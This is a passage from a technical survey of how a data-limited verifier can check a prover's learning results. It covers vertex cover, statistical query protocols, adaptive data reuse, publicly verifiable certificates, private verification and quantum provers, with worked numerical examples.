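Without help, the company needs on the order of n examples even to get within a factor of 2 of the smallest cover. Suppose 100 million devices form 25 million groups of four, and each group contains a single link between two unknown members. The smallest cover has 25 million devices, so the company may use up to 50 million. It can include three or more devices from at most two thirds of the groups. In each remaining group whose link it hasn't seen, it has at least a one-in-six chance of missing that link. The company therefore has to observe at least 5.3 million links to be 99% sure of missing no more than 1% of them.

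With a prover, order √n examples are enough if no device has more than a fixed number of links. The prover sends a list of all the links. The verifier checks the list with an identity tester and runs the greedy algorithm on it. The limit on links per device matters because a dense network can have order n² links, and the tester would then need order n examples.

An accepted list may still contain some errors. A few errors can change most of the links the greedy algorithm selects, but they have little effect on how many it selects. In a chain of five devices with the links 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–5, the algorithm selects 1–2 and 3–4. If the list omits 1–2, the algorithm selects 2–3 and 4–5 instead, which is still two links. Mutreja and Shafer prove that adding or removing one link never changes the number of selected links by more than one. The links whose status changes form a single path or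 loop, along which the old and new selections alternate, so neither selection can have more than one extra link. Each error in the list therefore changes the size of the cover by at most two devices.

For the 100 million devices, a list at total variation distance 0.1 from the truth has at most five million false or missing links in total. The verifier's cover is then at most ten million devices larger than the greedy algorithm's, which adds at most 0.1 to the loss. Ignoring constants, the identity test for this accuracy takes √25,000,000/0.1² = 500,000 examples, about a tenth of what the company needs without help.

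The verifier must also check that its set covers at least 99% of the links. To guarantee this, the identity test alone would need a distance of at most 0.01, which would take 50 million examples. Checking the coverage directly takes far less data. If a set leaves more than 1% of links uncovered, 299 random links will include an uncovered one with at least 95% probability.

The verifier can't succeed with far fewer than √n examples. A dishonest prover could claim that every group has a link when only a quarter do. The greedy cover would contain an eighth of the devices in the real network but half of those in the claimed one. Until the verifier sees the same link twice, its sample looks the same in both cases.

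The verifier's guarantee improves when the greedy algorithm does better than its worst case. Suppose the network consists of separate chains of four devices. If the algorithm considers the middle link of each chain first, it selects only that link and covers the chain with two devices, which is optimal. If it considers the outer links first, it selects both and uses all four devices. A verifier that guaranteed only twice the optimum could output every device in either case. Under the new definition, the verifier's loss must be at most 0.5 + ε in the first case, because the greedy algorithm's loss there is 0.5.

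### When the size of the smallest cover is known

The gap between solving the problem alone and verifying a solution becomes unbounded if both parties know that the smallest cover has exactly k devices. The prover proposes a set of k devices, and the verifier checks that the set covers every link in a random sample. Order log(1/δ)/ε examples are enough to catch any set that leaves more than a fraction ε of the links uncovered. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 299 examples, however large the network is. Without a prover, the company still needs order n examples.

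This resembles the realizable case of classification. Knowing k means knowing how good the best solution is, so the prover doesn't have to show that smaller covers are impossible.

The honest prover still has to find a cover of size k, which is NP-hard in general. If the buyer accepts sets of up to 2k devices, the prover can use the greedy algorithm, and the verifier's test stays the same. The lower bound of order n for a company without help also applies to covers of size 2k, so the gap remains unbounded.

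### Statistical queries

The vertex cover protocol relies on the fact that a few errors in the input to one particular algorithm barely change the size of its output. Mutreja and Shafer also give a protocol for a family of algorithms that learn about the population only through statistical queries.

A statistical query asks how likely a random example from D is to have some yes-or-no property q, such as "this patient smokes". An oracle with *tolerance* τ returns some number v that satisfies

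|v − P(q = 1)| ≤ τ.

If 20% of patients smoke and τ = 0.05, any answer from 0.15 to 0.25 is valid. The errors can depend on earlier queries and be as unhelpful as the tolerance allows, since the definition doesn't require them to be random.

A statistical query algorithm learns about data by sending batches of queries to an oracle, without access to individual examples. It uses the answers to each batch to choose the next, and continues until it produces an output. Kearns introduced this model. According to *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*, it includes most PAC learning algorithms and gradient descent, and the most notable exception is learning parities.

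Gradient descent, the usual basis for training neural networks, repeatedly adjusts each weight to reduce the average loss. The size and direction of each adjustment depend on an average over the population. An algorithm can estimate this average with yes-or-no queries about the binary digits of the numbers being averaged. For numbers between 0 and 1, the average equals ½ times the probability that the first digit is 1, plus ¼ times the probability that the second digit is 1, and so on. The first seven digits give the average to within 1/128, apart from the oracle's errors.

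### Partition size

A batch of queries divides the space of possible examples into regions. Two examples belong to the same region if every query in the batch has the same answer for both. The number of regions is the batch's *partition size*, s.

For example, the queries "over 50?" and "smoker?" divide a population of patients into four regions: older smokers, older non-smokers, younger smokers and younger non-smokers. The queries "over 50?" and "over 70?" create only three, since everyone over 70 is also over 50.

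The partition size can be much larger or much smaller than the number of queries. A batch of 20 queries about unrelated yes-or-no properties can have a partition size of 2²⁰, or about a million. If a batch instead measures the share of patients in every possible combination of 20 age bands, it contains about a million queries but has a partition size of only 20.

The probabilities of the regions determine the answer to every query in the batch. For instance, the share of patients over 50 is the share of older smokers plus the share of older non-smokers. If a list of region probabilities is within total variation distance τ of the truth, it gives every answer to within τ, because each query corresponds to an event made up of whole regions. So the verifier can check the batch all at once by running an identity tester on s outcomes.

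### The protocol

The verifier runs the algorithm A itself and asks the prover for the answers that A needs:

1. The verifier runs A until it produces a batch of queries. It works out the regions that the batch creates and sends them to the prover.
2. The prover replies with the fraction of its own examples that fall in each region.
3. The verifier sorts its examples into the same regions. It uses an identity tester to compare them with the prover's fractions, and rejects if they are more than τ apart according to the tester.
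4. The verifier adds up the fractions to get the answer to each query, and gives the answers to A.
5. The verifier repeats these steps for every batch until A produces an output.

Both parties know an upper limit b on the number of batches. The verifier rejects if A goes over this limit, so a dishonest prover can't keep A running forever by giving misleading answers.

The verifier uses the same examples in every test. The answers to its questions come from the prover and not from this sample, which avoids the risk that reusing data often carries when later questions depend on earlier answers. During the exchange, the prover learns only one fact about the sample, that no test has rejected yet. A dishonest prover must therefore choose its first serious lie without knowing whether the sample will expose it, and the identity tester rejects that lie with high probability.

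### Repeated runs and the final choice

If every answer is accurate to within τ, the verifier has carried out a valid run of A. But that run may have been an unlucky one. The verifier therefore runs A many times with fresh random choices. Then it measures the loss of each output on a second sample and keeps the output with the lowest measured loss. (For this step, the loss has to be an average over individual examples, as in classification, so that the verifier can estimate it from a sample.)

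How many runs does it take? Suppose that A's expected loss is 0.2. If the loss exceeded 0.25 in more than 80% of runs, the average would be above 0.2, so at least 20% of runs must have a loss of 0.25 or less. The proof applies this argument, known as Markov's inequality, to every possible expected loss. It shows that each run has a loss of at most Opt_A + ε/2 with probability at least ε/8. The protocol therefore uses

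k = 8·ln(4/δ)/ε

runs, rounded up. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is 351. Even if each run has only the minimum 1.25% chance of success, the probability that all 351 fail is about 1.2%.

The 1.25% figure is for the worst case, in which A's expected loss is close to 1. With an expected loss of 0.2, the same proof gives each run at least an 11% chance, so 38 runs would be enough. If A is deterministic, repeating it helps only if the prover's answers change between runs.

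### What the two parties pay

The verifier needs

m_V = √s·log(b/(εδ))/τ² + log(1/(εδ))/ε²

examples, up to a constant factor. The first term pays for the identity tests and the second for comparing the outputs of the different runs. The number of batches appears only inside a logarithm because the tests share one sample. Each test just has to be reliable enough that an honest prover is likely to pass all of them.

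The saving is largest when a batch contains a query for every combination of d regions, as in the example with age bands. Such a batch has VC dimension d, so answering all its queries takes at least order d/τ² random examples. The verifier needs order √d/τ², up to the logarithmic factor. The portfolio problem, which involves choosing n out of 2n items, is a case with a single batch.

With s = 10,000 regions, τ = 0.05, b = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the verifier needs about 400,000 examples, ignoring constants. Answering even one such batch without a prover would take four million. For these values of b, ε and δ, the verifier saves data when there are more than about 100 regions.

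The honest prover needs far more. Mutreja and Shafer give its sample as order

m_P = s³·log(bk/δ)/τ²,

which is about five quadrillion in the example. As in the threshold protocol, the cube comes from dividing the identity tester's narrow tolerance equally among the regions. The usual bound for learning a distribution would allow order s²/τ² examples for a single batch, or about 40 billion.

Both figures are too optimistic for an algorithm that chooses later batches based on earlier answers. In the proof, the prover answers every batch from the same sample, and the failure probabilities are added up as if the batches had been fixed before the prover drew that sample. But an adaptive algorithm's later queries depend on the sample through the earlier answers, so they may concern properties that are common in the sample only by chance. An honest prover would then report misleading fractions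 and fail the verifier's test. The prover can avoid this by drawing new examples for every batch, which multiplies its sample by up to bk, or 35,100 in the example. This doesn't affect soundness or the size of the verifier's sample.

### When there are too many regions

The protocol saves no data if a batch contains few queries but creates many regions. Suppose a batch contains queries about 40 unrelated yes-or-no properties. By Hoeffding's inequality, 1,476 examples are enough to estimate all 40 answers to within 0.05 with 95% probability. But the batch can have 2⁴⁰ regions, and the identity tester would then need about 2²⁰/0.05² examples, or 420 million, ignoring constants.

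Nested queries cause a milder version of the same problem. Suppose a batch consists of 1,000 queries, each for the share of patients with a hormone level below a different cut-off. The batch has 1,001 regions. Cut-offs form a class of VC dimension 1, so order 1/τ² examples are enough to estimate all the answers directly. The identity tester would need about 32 times as many.

In general, estimating the answers to a batch of VC dimension d takes order d/τ² examples. The identity tester therefore saves data only if √s is smaller than d, even before the logarithm in m_V is taken into account. The VC dimension can't exceed s, because a shattered set can contain at most one example from each region. The protocol is useful for batches that come near this limit by asking about a large share of the possible combinations of regions. (For other batches, a prover can still help if the verifier waits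 until all the queries are fixed and then estimates the answers directly.)

Gradient descent quickly falls outside the useful range as the number of weights grows. With one weight and seven binary digits, a batch creates at most 128 regions. With ten weights, it can create 128¹⁰, or about 10²¹, whose square root is about 34 billion. A neural network may have billions of weights. Mutreja and Shafer leave finding protocols for training such networks to others.

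The verifier must also find the regions. It can start with the whole space as one region and go through the queries one by one, splitting each region into the part where the answer is yes and the part where it is no, and discarding empty parts. With n queries, this takes on the order of n·s steps if the verifier can quickly tell whether a part is empty. This is easy for intervals. But suppose examples are strings of bits and each query asks whether at least one of three chosen bits has its specified value. Deciding whether any string satisfies a list of such conditions is the NP-complete problem 3-SAT. The theorem therefore covers only queries for which a fast test exists.

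### Which oracle the benchmark assumes

The expected loss of a statistical query algorithm depends on the oracle as well as the population, since the oracle may give any answer within the tolerance. Mutreja and Shafer show that this freedom can make the expected loss an absurd benchmark. Suppose there are 999 possible rules, the best is number 417, and the tolerance τ is 0.01. The algorithm queries the probability of an impossible event. The correct answer is 0, but the oracle returns 0.00417. The algorithm reads 417 from the digits and outputs that rule.

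Every answer in this exchange is valid, and the algorithm finds the best of the 999 rules with a single meaningless query. If this result were the benchmark, the verifier would have to match that rule. The protocol couldn't achieve this, because an honest prover would report the true value, 0, and the algorithm would learn nothing.

The theorem therefore uses the valid oracle that makes A's expected loss as high as possible. There may be no single worst oracle, so the proof takes one whose expected loss is within ε/4 of the supremum over valid oracles. This choice fits what the verifier can enforce, because an identity tester can't reliably detect errors smaller than τ. A dishonest prover can distort the answers by that much and in effect act as the worst valid oracle, but it can't do more damage without risking rejection.

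This benchmark can be weaker than A's usual performance. Suppose A compares two rules with losses of 0.20 and 0.24 by asking for each loss with tolerance τ = 0.03. An oracle may return 0.23 for the first and 0.21 for the second, so A picks the worse rule and the benchmark is 0.24. With τ = 0.01, no valid oracle can reverse the order, and the benchmark falls to 0.20, but the first term of the verifier's sample size grows ninefold because it is proportional to 1/τ². Picking the worse rule adds only 0.04 to the loss in this example, but in an algorithm that takes many steps, small errors may build up until the worst case is far from the typical one.

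Mutreja and Shafer mention a more benign alternative, in which the oracle answers each query with the observed frequency in a fresh random sample. This is closer to how people run such algorithms, but their theorem doesn't cover it.

*Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms* doesn't compare losses, so it doesn't have to choose an oracle. It starts from a set of acceptable outputs for each population and requires the algorithm to produce one of them with any valid oracle (with high probability, if the algorithm is randomized). The trick with rule 417 fails this requirement because it doesn't work with an oracle that answers 0. For an algorithm with no proven guarantee, one can count an output as acceptable if it comes with a complete record of queries and answers that could have come from a valid run on the buyer's population. The buyer then knows that the algorithm could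 have produced the seller's result from accurate answers, but not how that result compares with the algorithm's average.

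## Adaptive queries and certificates that anyone can check

Checking a statistical query algorithm can take far less data than running it, even if its queries create too many regions for an identity tester. Running it takes a lot of data because it is adaptive, meaning it chooses each query after seeing the answers to earlier ones. A verifier who waits until the run ends only has to check a fixed list of queries and answers.

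### How reused data misleads

Suppose an analyst has 10,000 patient records, each with 10,000 yes-or-no features and a yes-or-no label, and all of these values are independent fair coin tosses. No rule can predict a new patient's label correctly more than half of the time. The analyst first asks how often each feature agrees with the label. The answers computed from the sample are all within about 0.02 of the true value, 1/2. The analyst then builds a rule that predicts the label by majority vote. Each feature that agreed with the label more than half of the time votes for its own value, and every other feature votes for the opposite of its value. Finally, the analyst asks how often this rule is right. It is right on about 79% of the sample, but its true accuracy is 50%.

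The last answer is wrong because the earlier ones revealed chance patterns in this sample, and the rule adds up 10,000 of them. The number of queries doesn't explain the error. If the analyst had fixed all 10,001 queries in advance, Hoeffding's inequality shows that estimates from the same sample would all have been within 0.026 of the true values with 95% probability.

### Reusing a sample safely

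Drawing a fresh sample for each of Q queries would avoid the problem, but it takes order Q/τ² examples for a tolerance of τ. Fewer examples are enough if each answer reveals little about the sample. In *Subsampling Suffices for Adaptive Data Analysis*, Blanc (2023) gives a simple mechanism for this. For each query, it draws a small random subsample and reports the fraction of examples in it for which the answer is yes.

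In the example, answers from subsamples of 100 records are typically off by 0.05. This noise hides the sample's own deviations from 1/2, which are about 0.005. A rule built from the noisy answers is right on only about 53% of the sample, so the sample is less misleading than before.

Blanc proves that order √Q/τ² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For Q = 1,000,000 and τ = 0.05, that is 400,000 examples, ignoring those factors. Each answer uses about 400 of them, and the million answers together reveal only about a hundredth of a bit per example.

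Steinke and Ullman proved in 2015 that, for a fixed tolerance, any method needs at least order √Q examples if the space of possible examples is large enough. If one-way functions exist, the same bound holds for polynomial-time methods in smaller spaces.

Random noise is also necessary if the analyst has unlimited computing power. With n examples, a randomized method can answer about n² queries, but Cohen, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Is Randomness Necessary for Adaptive Data Analysis?* that such an analyst can defeat any deterministic method after roughly n queries. The analyst chooses queries for which any accurate answer rules out a constant fraction of the samples the method might hold. When only one sample is left, the analyst asks a query that fits it by chance.

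*Adaptive Data Analysis and Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) improved the dependence on the tolerance. It showed that order √Q/τ + 1/τ² examples are enough, up to logarithmic factors, which nearly matches the known lower bounds. The table compares these methods with the number of examples needed to check a fixed list of queries. It ignores constants in every row and logarithmic factors in all but the last.

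| Task | Examples | For Q = 1,000,000 and τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer each query from fresh data | Q/τ² | 400,000,000 |
| Reuse a sample (Blanc) | √Q/τ² | 400,000 |
| Reuse a sample (Gribelyuk and colleagues) | √Q/τ + 1/τ² | 20,400 |
| Check a fixed list of answers | ln(Q)/τ² | 5,500 |

### Checking after the run

The last row is the basis of a simple protocol. The verifier runs the algorithm and passes its queries to the prover, who answers them. The verifier doesn't use its own sample until the run is over, so neither the queries nor the answers can depend on that sample. Hoeffding's inequality therefore applies to the whole list, however adaptively the algorithm chose the queries. For a million queries, 3,501 examples are enough to estimate every answer to within 0.05 with 95% probability.

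Mutreja and Shafer describe this check in the 2026 version of their paper. Ngo and Kim discovered it independently and developed it much further in *Publicly-Verifiable Certificates for Statistical Algorithms*.

Checking all the answers at the end also solves the problem of batches with too many regions. An identity tester needs about 420 million examples for one batch of queries about 40 unrelated properties. If an algorithm sends a hundred such batches, the verifier can check all 4,000 answers with 2,397 examples.

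Several things can narrow the gap between √Q and log Q, which Ngo and Kim describe as exponential. With the method of Gribelyuk and colleagues, the √Q/τ term stops mattering once τ is below 1/√Q. Running the algorithm then takes order 1/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, and checking it takes at least as many.

The gap is also small if the algorithm sends only a few batches. An analyst can use a fresh part of the sample for each batch, so for b batches the verifier saves at most a factor of about b. *Program Analysis for Adaptive Data Analysis* (2026) proposes splitting the data when there are two batches and adding random noise when there are many.

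If the space of possible examples is known and finite, the number of examples needed to answer the queries can depend on the size of that space instead of on √Q. For records with 100 yes-or-no features, Gribelyuk and colleagues' bound is about 8/τ², ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. But the method behind it maintains a distribution over all of the roughly 10³⁰ possible records, so in this case the prover mainly saves the verifier computing time. *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026) gives an efficient method that needs only order log Q examples if the data is well spread out relative to a known distribution.

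### When an identity tester does better

For some algorithms, an identity tester beats the check at the end. Mutreja and Shafer give the example of an analyst who works in T steps. In each step, the analyst divides the population into d regions and asks for the probability of every possible combination of them, which makes 2^d queries. The whole run has T·2^d queries, and the logarithm of this number is of order d + log T. Checking the answers at the end therefore takes order

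(d + log T)/τ²

examples. Testing the region probabilities at each step takes only order √d·log(T)/τ². If d = √T, this grows like T^(1/4), apart from the logarithm, compared with T^(1/2) for the check at the end.

The logarithm reduces the identity tester's advantage at realistic sizes. For T = 1,000,000 and d = 1,000, the two numbers are about 1,014/τ² and 437/τ², so the identity tester's is smaller by a factor of only 2.3. For T = 10¹² and d = 1,000,000, the factor is about 36.

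### Publishing the answers once

In both protocols, the prover has to be available while the verifier runs the algorithm, and has to repeat the process for each new verifier. Ngo and Kim's scheme removes this interaction. The prover publishes a hypothesis h with a *publicly verifiable certificate of statistical validity*, and anyone with a modest sample can check the pair.

The prover's population D_P may differ from the verifier's population D_V. For example, a large hospital might publish a model that clinics in other countries want to use. Let G(D) be the set of outputs that are acceptable for a population D, such as all ε-good rules. The scheme must satisfy two conditions, each with high probability:

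- **Completeness:** if D_P = D_V, the verifier accepts an honest prover's certificate, and h belongs to G(D_V).
- **Universal soundness:** for every population D_V and every prover, the verifier either rejects or h belongs to G(D_V).

Universal soundness is ordinary soundness in a different setting, since ordinary soundness already covers a prover that learned from the wrong population.

If the clinic accepts, the published answers are accurate enough for its own patients, so the algorithm could have produced the same model from the clinic's population. The clinic's patients may still differ from the hospital's in any way that the algorithm's queries didn't measure.

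A rejection doesn't show that the model is bad either. Suppose one query measures the share of patients over 50, and the clinic's patients are much older than the hospital's. The clinic will reject the certificate even if the model predicts equally well for both groups.

### Certificates for deterministic algorithms

The construction is simplest for a deterministic algorithm A that produces an acceptable output whenever the answers to its queries are accurate to within τ.

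1. The prover runs A, answering each query to within τ/3, and publishes the output h and the list of answers.
2. The verifier runs A again, using the published answers. It rejects if they don't lead A to the output h.
3. The verifier estimates the answer to every query in this run from its own sample, to within τ/3. It rejects if any estimate differs from the published answer by more than 2τ/3.

If the populations are the same, an honest prover's answer and the verifier's estimate are both within τ/3 of the truth, so they differ by at most 2τ/3. If the verifier accepts, every published answer is within 2τ/3 of the verifier's estimate, which is within τ/3 of the truth for the verifier's population, so every answer is within τ of that truth. The second step was then a valid run of A on that population, so h is acceptable.

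Without the second step, a dishonest prover could publish a worthless model next to a list of accurate but irrelevant statistics.

The certificate can be short because it doesn't have to include the queries. A is deterministic, so the verifier reproduces them by running it. At one byte per answer, a certificate for a million queries takes up one megabyte.

For τ = 0.05, the verifier needs 31,508 examples to estimate a million answers to within 0.0167 with 95% confidence. This is nine times as many as the simple check needs, because the tolerance is a third as large. Gribelyuk and colleagues' formula gives 20,400 examples for running the algorithm without a prover, but it leaves out constants and an unspecified power of a logarithm that is about 20 here, so it is unclear how much data a certificate saves at this size. For a trillion queries, the same formula gives 20 million examples, while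 the verifier needs about 56,000.

Many people may check the same certificate, and each check has its own failure probability, δ. If δ is reduced to one in a million, a thousand clinics will probably all reject a false certificate, but each clinic then needs about 51,000 examples instead of 31,508.

### How different the populations may be

Completeness covers only identical populations, and Ngo and Kim leave a more tolerant version to future work. If the true answers for the two populations differ even slightly, the two parties' errors can push an honest certificate over the limit of 2τ/3. If both parties' estimates are accurate to within τ/3 and any of the true answers differ by more than 4τ/3, the verifier is sure to reject.

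More data would let the verifier tolerate some difference between the two populations. Suppose both parties estimate every answer to within τ/6 and the verifier allows a difference of 5τ/6. An accepted answer is still within 5τ/6 + τ/6 = τ of the truth, so soundness is unaffected. The verifier now accepts an honest certificate whenever the two populations differ by at most τ/2 on every query, but it needs four times as many examples.

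### What goes wrong with random choices

Many algorithms make random choices, for instance to pick a starting point. Suppose an algorithm fails for 1% of its starting points. A dishonest prover can try different starting points until it finds a bad one, then publish that run. All the answers will be accurate, so the verifier will accept a bad model.

The prover therefore must not choose the coin tosses. Ngo and Kim divide a run into *epochs*. The algorithm draws a random string at the start of each epoch, then runs deterministically until the next. Gradient descent from a random starting point has one epoch. Stochastic gradient descent, which picks new random examples at every step, can have as many epochs as steps.

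In an interactive protocol, the verifier can supply the randomness by sending the prover a new random string at the start of each epoch. The prover runs that epoch and returns the answers. At the end, the verifier checks all the answers in a single batch.

But the prover now knows the coin tosses when it answers the queries, and some algorithms work only if the tosses stay secret. An artificial example uses the trick with rule 417, in which an oracle hides a number in its answer about an impossible event. Suppose an algorithm picks a random three-digit number and outputs a bad rule if the hidden number matches it. An oracle that doesn't know the algorithm's number can make the algorithm fail at most once in a thousand runs on average, but an oracle that knows it can make the algorithm fail every time.

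Ngo and Kim call an oracle that sees the coin tosses so far a *public-state oracle*. Their certificates cover only algorithms that succeed with every such oracle. For other algorithms, the verifier can keep the coin tosses secret by running the algorithm itself and sending the prover only the queries. The verifier can still check all the answers at the end, but this approach requires interaction.

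### Replacing the verifier's coins with a hash function

Ngo and Kim turn the interactive protocol into a certificate using a standard technique that Fiat and Shamir introduced in 1986. The technique uses a public hash function, which turns any text into a random-looking string. The prover obtains each random string by applying this function to its own messages up to that point. The verifier can recompute the strings and confirm that the prover didn't choose them freely.

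A dishonest prover can still change a message slightly, compute the new string and see whether it is more favourable. If the interactive protocol has ℓ epochs and a dishonest prover succeeds with probability at most γ, then a prover that evaluates the hash function t times succeeds with probability at most

C(t + ℓ, ℓ) · γ,

where C(t + ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ items out of t + ℓ. With one epoch, the factor is t + 1. A prover that makes a trillion attempts then succeeds with probability at most about 10⁻⁸ if γ is 10⁻²⁰. With ten epochs, the factor for a trillion attempts is about 3 × 10¹¹³, so the bound is useless unless γ is extraordinarily small. Ngo and Kim therefore state their main result for algorithms with a constant number of epochs, which leaves out typical uses of stochastic gradient descent.

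An algorithm could reduce its epochs to one by tossing all its coins at the start, but it would then have to succeed even though the oracle sees every future coin toss as well. Ngo and Kim suggest looking for learning algorithms that work with weaker randomness, since this might reduce the number of epochs.

The prover's repeated attempts don't affect the verifier's sampling error. The hash computation doesn't use the verifier's examples, so the prover can't find out which false answers those examples would fail to expose.

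These certificates need more assumptions than the deterministic ones, which are sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. Their soundness is *computational*, meaning that it holds only against provers with limited computing power, because an unlimited prover could keep trying until it found a favourable string. The proof also uses the *random oracle model*, which treats the hash function as a truly random function that everyone can evaluate. No real hash function is truly random, and cryptographers have constructed artificial protocols that are secure in this model but insecure with any real hash function. A proof in the model is usually considered strong evidence of security, but not a guarantee.

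### Why agnostic learning takes so many queries

Checking k answers at the end takes order log(k)/τ² examples, but Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound for agnostic learning is of order √d/ε². If the tolerance τ is about ε, both can hold only if

log k ≥ c·√d, so k ≥ 2^(c√d),

for some constant c > 0.

With τ = ε and the constants from Hoeffding's inequality and from Mutreja and Shafer's proof, the result is a few thousand queries for d = 100 million and about 10⁴⁷ for d = 10 billion.

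Ngo and Kim prove this for protocols whose guarantee holds with every public-state oracle and in which the verifier reveals all its queries to the prover. The verifier may keep its coin tosses secret, and the two parties may exchange any number of messages.

Two simple ways to learn a class on d shattered points from queries don't reduce the number of examples needed. An algorithm could ask for the loss of each of the 2^d possible labellings. The number of examples needed to check the answers grows with the logarithm of the number of queries, so checking would take order d/ε² examples, as many as learning. Alternatively, the algorithm could ask for the probability of each of the 2d labelled points. This requires far fewer queries, but the errors can add up over the points, so the algorithm needs a tolerance of order ε/d. Checking the answers that precisely would take order d²·log(d)/ε² examples,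 far more than learning.

The second attempt is consistent with the bound on queries because its tolerance is much smaller than ε. For a general tolerance τ, the same argument gives k ≥ 2^(c√d·(τ/ε)²), which is a weak bound when τ is far below ε.

The bound on queries is also a bound on computing time, since the verifier spends at least one step on each query. A protocol of this kind may need few examples, but its verifier can't run in polynomial time for classes with a large VC dimension. Certificates don't save the verifier computing time anyway, because it has to rerun the whole algorithm.

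This limit applies to statistical queries, not to verification in general. Mutreja and Shafer's verifier for unions of intervals runs in polynomial time and needs only order √d examples for a fixed ε. It uses an identity tester, which can check pairs of examples for matches. A statistical query concerns a property of one example at a time, so it can't directly test whether two examples match.

### Keeping the verifier's data private

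A clinic that announces whether it accepted a certificate reveals something about the patients in its sample. *Differential privacy* limits how much it reveals. A procedure is η-differentially private if changing one person's record changes the probability of any outcome by at most a factor of e^η. With η = 0.1, the probability changes by at most about 10%.

Answering k queries privately is expensive, since every answer reveals a little more. But the verifier only has to announce one thing, acceptance or rejection. Ngo and Kim give a private verifier that needs order

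log(k/β)/τ² + log(k/β)/(τη)

examples for a failure probability of β. The second term is the price of privacy, and it is no larger than the first as long as η is at least τ.

Their verifier computes the difference between each published answer and its own estimate. It then picks one query at random, strongly favouring those with large differences, and rejects if that query's difference is above τ/2. As written, this procedure is not quite private. If there is only one query, the verifier always picks it and compares the exact difference with τ/2, so changing a single patient's record can turn certain acceptance into certain rejection.

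A standard remedy is to add random noise to the largest difference before comparing it with the threshold. Changing one of m records changes the largest difference by at most 1/m, so noise of order 1/(mη) is enough. This also removes the factor of log k from the overhead that privacy adds. With 31,508 examples and η = 1, the noise is below 0.0001 with 95% probability, which is negligible next to a tolerance of 0.05.

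The certificate contains a million published answers about the hospital's patients, so they don't have the privacy that the clinic has. An honest prover can protect them with little overhead by adding the same kind of noise that makes it safe to reuse a sample, but a dishonest one may ignore the rules and publish anything it knows about them. Ngo and Kim propose combining their certificates with an existing method for proving that published statistics came from a differentially private procedure.

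## Quantum provers, competing provers and tasks beyond classification

In the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol, the prover must be able to query the label of any string. A prover with quantum data can find the large Fourier coefficients without queries. *Classical Verification of Quantum Learning* (Caro, Hinsche and colleagues, 2023) shows how a verifier with an ordinary computer and random examples can check the result.

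### Finding coefficients with quantum data

A quantum example for a function f is a superposition of all n-bit strings, each paired with its label. Measuring it directly gives one random string and its label, so a quantum example is at least as useful as an ordinary one. The prover can instead apply a standard operation, the Hadamard gate, to every bit of the state before measuring. This measurement succeeds half of the time, and a successful measurement returns each set S with probability f̂(S)². For the majority of three bits, the four sets with nonzero coefficients each come up in a quarter of successful measurements. A set with a coefficient of 0.1 comes up in about one in a hundred, regardless of n.

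Nobody knows how to do this with the usual quantum examples if the labels are random. Caro and colleagues therefore define another kind, in which preparing each copy begins with drawing one label for every string from the true label probabilities. Measuring these examples gives each set with the right probability, to within 2^(−n). Their results for random labels assume that the prover has such examples.

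When the labels are fixed, a prover who prepares quantum examples by running a program for f could use the same program to answer queries. The quantum protocol therefore matters mainly when the quantum data comes from another source.

### Checking that the list is complete

The prover sends a list of sets, and the verifier estimates their coefficients from random examples. As before, if the squares of these coefficients add up to much less than 1, the rest could come from one large coefficient that the prover omitted or from many tiny ones.

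Caro and colleagues rule out tiny coefficients by assuming that every nonzero coefficient has a size of at least ϑ. There can then be at most 1/ϑ² nonzero coefficients, and an honest prover can list them all. For the majority of three bits, ϑ is 1/2 and the squares of the four listed coefficients add up to 1. If a dishonest prover leaves one out, the total falls to 3/4.

Suppose the verifier wants a parity that is ε-good. It rejects if the estimated squares add up to less than 1 − ε²/8. Its estimates are accurate enough that the squares of any omitted coefficients then add up to at most ε²/4, so none of them can be larger than ε/2. The verifier outputs the parity on the list with the largest estimated coefficient. This takes order

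log(1/(δϑ²)) / (ε⁴ϑ⁴)

random examples and a single message from the prover. For ϑ = 0.5 and ε = 0.1, that is 160,000 examples, ignoring constants and the logarithm. The number does not depend on n.

With fixed labels, soundness holds even if the promise is false, because the squares always add up to 1. If the promise is false, though, an honest prover's list may fall short, and the verifier will reject it.

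Unlike the interactive Goldreich–Levin protocol, the test also works with noisy labels if the verifier knows the noise rate. If each label has a 10% chance of being wrong, every coefficient shrinks to 80% of its size, so the squares add up to 0.64 instead of 1, and the verifier compares the sum of squares for the listed coefficients with 0.64.

For t-sparse functions, the verifier keeps the t largest coefficients on the list. The resulting rule mislabels an example with probability at most 2·Opt + ε. With squared error as the loss, the factor of 2 disappears.

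### What the verifier gains

Finding the best parity from random examples with noisy labels includes the learning parity with noise (LPN) problem as a special case. If LPN is as hard as researchers believe, the verifier can't solve this task alone in polynomial time, but it can with the quantum prover's help.

A verifier limited to statistical queries benefits from the prover even without that assumption. Kearns proved that no efficient algorithm can learn parities from such queries, but the verifier can check the prover's list with on the order of 1/ϑ² of them.

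The result is weaker for fixed labels and random examples. The prover still saves data, because a learner without a prover needs on the order of n examples to identify a parity. But Caro and colleagues know of no proof that the task takes a learner without a prover a long time when every nonzero coefficient is large.

For classes of VC dimension d and arbitrary distributions, quantum data brings no comparable benefit. Learning still takes on the order of d/ε² of the new quantum examples, up to logarithmic factors, and Mutreja and Shafer's lower bound of √d/ε² for the verifier still holds.

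### When the noise rate is uncertain

If the verifier knows only that the sum of the squares is between a² and b², Caro and colleagues guarantee an accuracy of ε only for ε ≥ 2√(b² − a²). This restriction is severe, because even if the verifier knows that the noise rate is between 9% and 10%, the sum can be anywhere from 0.64 to 0.6724, and ε must be at least 0.36.

The verifier could do better by using the promise about ϑ in its test. A missing coefficient lowers the total by at least ϑ², so the verifier can detect the omission whenever b² − a² is smaller than ϑ². In the example, a noisy parity has a single coefficient of at least 0.8, so a list without it has a total of 0 instead of at least 0.64.

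But the verifier does need some knowledge of the total. Suppose it knows only that the total lies between 0 and 0.64. A dishonest prover can then claim that the labels are pure noise and send an empty list. To refute this, the verifier would have to tell a noisy parity from pure noise, which Caro and colleagues prove takes order n examples. It would also take more than polynomial time under a standard version of the LPN assumption.

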